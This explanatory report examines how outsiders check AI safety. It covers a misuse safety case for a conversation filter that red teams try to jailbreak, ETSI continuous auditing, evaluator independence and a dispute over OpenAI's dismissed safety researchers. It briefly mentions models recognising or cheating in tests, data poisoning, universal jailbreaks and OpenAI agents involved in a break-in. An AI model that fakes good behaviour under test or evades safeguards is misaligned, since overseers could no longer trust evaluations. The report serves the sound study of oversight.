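Embedded evaluators, a newer variant, would work inside the company. Bak-Coleman traces the idea to the resident inspectors of the American nuclear industry. Embedded evaluators could see unreleased models and question staff as problems arose, but they might find it harder to criticise people they worked with every day.

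A developer cannot decline an audit that the law requires, but it may still choose and pay the auditor, as in Illinois. A government tester does not depend on the developer for fees, but may depend on it for access.

A more independent check can be less thorough. An invited evaluator with three months' access to an unprotected model will probably learn more about a classifier than a government tester with a week's access through an ordinary account.

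### A safety case for a conversation filter

A developer can present its evidence to outsiders in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In the first, the developer argues that the model is not capable of giving dangerous help. In the second, the only kind to which a filter is relevant, the developer accepts that the model is capable of giving such help but argues that safeguards prevent it.

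*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed example of the second kind. It follows the five-step principles for evaluating safeguards from the UK AI Security Institute, where some of the team worked. The developer states what the safeguards have to prevent, describes them, evaluates them, plans how to respond to the results, and combines the evidence into an argument.

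Suppose a company claims that its chatbot, with a conversation filter and account bans, will add no more than 0.05 successful biological attacks a year, or one every 20 years. The company is concerned about novices, whom Clymer and colleagues define as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

The company could measure its safeguards in four steps:

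1. **Write the requests.** Specialists write a set of harmful requests that represent what a novice would need to know.
2. **Attack the filter.** A red team tries to get useful answers, and the company records how long each one takes. It grades answers from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model).
3. **Add the cost of bans.** Testers keep their accounts, because constant bans would interrupt the test, but the company adds time to their scores whenever it would have banned them. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks.
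4. **Estimate the risk.** The company calculates how many novices would still succeed, given how long they are willing to keep trying.

The last step uses this formula:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here R is the expected harm per year, a is the number of attempts and D is the harm from each success. p(t) is the chance of success after t days, and f(t) describes how long people persist. The company calculates R for a world without its model and for a world with the protected model, and the difference is the risk the model adds.

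The safeguards affect p(t) by slowing people down. Suppose that novices make 100 attempts a year, of which 80 end after 30 days and 20 after 90 days. For every day of useful answers, they have to spend two more days getting round the safeguards. Someone who works for 90 days with the protected model therefore gets only as far as someone who works for 30 days with an unprotected one. Counting each successful attack as one unit of harm, the result might be:

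| | Chance of success after 30 days | Chance of success after 90 days | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.036 |
| Unprotected model | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.26 |
| Protected model | 0.05% | 0.2% | 0.08 |

The protected model adds 0.08 − 0.036 = 0.044 successful attacks a year, just below the company's limit of 0.05. Without safeguards it would add 0.224, so the safeguards remove about 80% of the added risk. But this result depends on a guess about how many attacks criminals will attempt, as well as on the test of the filter. If there were 120 attempts a year instead of 100, the added risk would be 0.053, which is above the limit, even though the filter worked just as well.

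The company has to support several subclaims to complete the safety case. The table adapts these subclaims, and most of the evidence for them, from Clymer and colleagues. The last column suggests who a sceptical outsider would have most reason to believe.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Who could credibly supply it |
|---|---|---|
| The model adds serious biological risk only by helping novices along one known route | Capability tests without safeguards, and experts' assessment of the results | Government biologists, who may know of threats that the company does not |
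| The test requests resemble those novices would make | Specialists' judgement | Biosecurity experts whom the company did not choose |
| The safeguards in the test are no stronger than those in real use | Records of versions and settings | The company, if an auditor can compare the records with the live service |
| The testers are more skilled than novices, have at least equal resources and want to succeed | Qualifications, hours, pay and contracts | An outside red team, with an auditor checking its contract |
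| The model behaves the same way in tests and in real use | Research on whether models recognise or cheat in tests | An evaluator with access to the model's internal activity |
| Replacing a banned account takes at least as long as the company assumes | Attempts to pass the identity checks | Specialists in online fraud |
| The calculation does not understate the risk | Estimates of attempts, persistence, success and harm | Government or independent experts |
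| If the filter suddenly stopped working, the risk would stay below the limit for at least a month | Simulations | Anyone, if the company publishes the program and its assumptions |
| The company would correct the problem within a month | Its written policy, and records of practice drills and earlier repairs | The company, with an auditor checking the records |
| The company will keep the safeguards running | Its commitments and live logs | An auditor who checks repeatedly |

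The company can credibly supply many of the records itself because an auditor can check them, but judgements are harder to check. Clymer and colleagues list only expert assessment as evidence for the choice of requests, the risk calculation and the simulation. A company that picked the experts could get the answers it wanted without anyone lying.

Clymer and colleagues require that the red team receive large payments for breaking the safeguards and have no other incentive, such as shares in the company, that might distort its work. Employees with shares would not qualify. The company may train the filter on the team's attacks only through the same routine repairs it makes for attacks by real users.

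In one simulation, the risk exceeded the limit three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a company that responded within one month would have time to spare. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the one-month figure is arbitrary, and that this kind of safety case is hard to make when someone could cause serious harm with a few requests. A one-month response would be far too slow for a cyber-attack that took an afternoon.

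Parts of the argument are also out of date. Clymer and colleagues wrote in May 2025 that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. Anthropic's Claude Opus has since become better at recognising tests. A model can recognise a test without cheating in it, but a company making this subclaim today would need newer evidence.

They dismissed data poisoning, arguing that nobody able to poison a model would want to help novices make pathogens. This is plausible for biological weapons but less so for hacking, since criminals might poison a model to make money.

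Clymer and colleagues call their risk calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but it is still useful because outsiders can see its assumptions and challenge them. For example, they can ask why the company expected 100 attempts instead of 120. They couldn't have asked that if the company had said only that its filter missed 2% of attacks.

### How continuous auditing works

A safety case or audit can go out of date as soon as the developer updates its model. ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), the technical specification TS 104 008, sets out a way for software to repeat much of the assessment automatically. A company first turns each general requirement into something a program can measure:

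1. It collects the requirements that apply to its system from laws, standards and its own policies.
2. It sorts them into quality dimensions, such as privacy or cybersecurity, and identifies the risks in each.
3. For each risk, it writes a measurable requirement and decides how often to check it.
4. It chooses a metric and a threshold, and justifies the threshold by how people will use the system.
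5. It sets up an automatic measurement and decides how long to keep the results.

The software then collects logs, test results and samples of the system's answers, compares the measurements with the thresholds and updates the system's conformity status. It does this on a schedule, whenever the company deploys a new model, and after warning signs such as a security anomaly.

ETSI gives the example of an assistant that summarises customers' messages and drafts replies. Its answers and logs must not contain unprotected personal details, a requirement that comes partly from data-protection law. The company measures the share of answers and log entries in which a scanner detects such details, and its threshold is 0.5%. The scanner runs every week and after each new release. In the sample report, it finds personal details in 0.3% of items, so the system's status is "conformant".

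This figure includes only the leaks that the scanner detected. If we ignore false alarms, the scanner has to catch at least 60% of leaks for the true rate to be within the limit:

0.3% ÷ 0.6 = 0.5%

If the scanner caught only 40%, the true rate would be 0.75%, and the company would have declared a failing system conformant. ETSI partly anticipates this problem by requiring companies to identify the sources of uncertainty in a measurement, including any AI in the measuring tool. This scanner uses an AI model to find names, so an auditor would have good grounds to ask for its miss rate, which the sample report does not give.

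A filter against biological misuse would have the same limitation. Live monitoring could show that the filter checked every conversation and how quickly staff fixed known weaknesses, but not how many dangerous conversations got through. The company could add a scheduled test, such as sending 500 known attacks through the filter every night. This would reveal within a day that an update had broken something, but it would not measure how well the filter stops attacks that nobody had thought of.

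A company's model can also fail the automatic assessment. In ETSI's other example, a model that predicts sales scores 0.27 for changes in customer behaviour, above its limit of 0.20. The software marks the model as temporarily non-conformant, and the company has eight days to retrain it.

ETSI describes three ways to use the results:

- **Self-assessment:** the company reviews the report and records its own conformity status.
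- **Third-party assessment:** an independent body gets the report and evidence, possibly through an automatic connection, and reaches its own conclusion.
- **Certification:** an accredited body audits the evidence and can issue a "living certificate", which it could renew or revoke as new data arrive.

In all three, the company defines the scope and metrics and supplies the evidence. An outside auditor verifies or formally accepts those choices, then assesses the evidence. Because software does the arithmetic, the auditor's main work is to decide whether the company chose the right requirements, justified its thresholds, and used measurements that would reveal a failure. The auditor also has to make sure the data are complete. ETSI makes the company liable for the integrity of its evidence, but a careless company could leave one server's logs out of the feed, and the software would report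 on the rest without flagging the gap.

For the body that assesses conformity, ETSI lists test protocols, results and audit logs. For regulators, it lists the conformity status, deviations related to risk and the relevant legal requirements. A regulator that received only the documents on its own list might know that a filter had passed without knowing how it was tested, and would have to request the details.

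A company can also import a supplier's conformity status automatically. If the supplier assessed its own filter, every company that buys the filter could base its assessment on that one supplier's judgement.

ETSI acknowledges that the EU AI Act does not explicitly require this method, though it expects future harmonised standards to require continuous assessment.

### The new profession of AI evaluators

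Demand for outside checks grew quickly in 2026. Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with third-party evaluators in September. Huo also reports doubts about the science and about evaluators' independence.

Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), first published by the Californian news organisation CalMatters, describes evaluators as "a new class of professionals". More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter supporting standards for independent evaluation, and nearly 30 countries backed a joint statement calling for such evaluations.

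California has moved faster to set standards for evaluators than to require developers to use them. In June 2026, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in *SB 813* (2026), a bill analysis, that lawmakers had proposed several independent audit requirements but enacted none. In September, Governor Newsom signed the state's two laws on evaluators and appointed experts to recommend by November whether the most advanced developers should have to accept embedded evaluators and whether the state should define an adequate audit.

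Evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a state legislator who worked on both laws, said evaluators had told her they had to be careful because "we want them to let us back in". She asked what they avoid saying as a result. Her account is second-hand and she did not name the evaluators, but the incentive is obvious, because an evaluator that loses access to a leading company loses income and much of what makes its work valuable.

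The AI Evaluator Forum, which organised the letter, has published a standard called AEF-1 on the minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that it has several gaps:

- Its check on employment does not cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers.
- It requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a developer's competitor but does not expressly forbid a competitor to control them.
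- It cannot stop a company from using future access to influence a current evaluation.
- It allows donors to evaluators to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

Bak-Coleman also says that many of the Forum's members depend on charities linked to the effective altruism movement, which funds much work on AI risk, and that staff move between evaluators and AI companies. The chief executive of one member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. These connections are possible conflicts of interest, but they are not evidence that anyone softened a finding. A former employee may also know better than anyone where a company's weaknesses are.

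People who write about AI policy move between the same organisations. The Carnegie report on California's law by Ziosi and colleagues discloses that one member of its writing group has since joined Anthropic and one adviser has joined OpenAI. If evaluators had to avoid everyone with such connections, they might have few experts left to hire. It would be more practical to require disclosure and a waiting period before people move between developers and evaluators.

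AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to letting developers choose their own safety auditors, as they could under proposals for the government to license competing private verifiers. It would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated a risk would lose its own money, so it would have a financial reason to test a developer's filter properly. This should work best for common losses, such as fraud. An insurer could underestimate the risk of a biological attack and still make a profit every year for 20 years, and then one attack might cost more than it could pay. Insurers would also need qualified people to assess filters, so the shortage of evaluators would remain.

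### The dispute over OpenAI's dismissed researchers

An outside evaluator also needs the developer's employees to explain what happened. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in METR to investigate what OpenAI's agents had done, and METR published a detailed report in late August 2026.

On 9 October, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. OpenAI gave few details but said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

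The researchers gave a different account. Korbak said he was told he had been fired over how he communicated with METR, and he said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety above its near-term interests.

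Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. A company has legitimate reasons to control information about its security, especially after a break-in, and an employee could break the rules while trying to help an investigation. But OpenAI has not said publicly what the researchers shared, so outsiders cannot judge whether the information was dangerous or merely embarrassing.

In their letter, the researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. They also urged the company to keep its promise to allow third-party safety monitors inside it. An embedded monitor would depend heavily on conversations with staff. If employees think they could be fired for a candid answer, they may wait for a lawyer's approval or say nothing, and the monitor may not know what to ask for.

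METR published its report on Hugging Face about six weeks before OpenAI announced the dismissals, so any effect on what employees tell evaluators would show up in later investigations. To reduce the risk, a developer and an evaluator could agree in writing before an investigation starts on which employees may talk to the evaluator, what they may share and who decides in doubtful cases.
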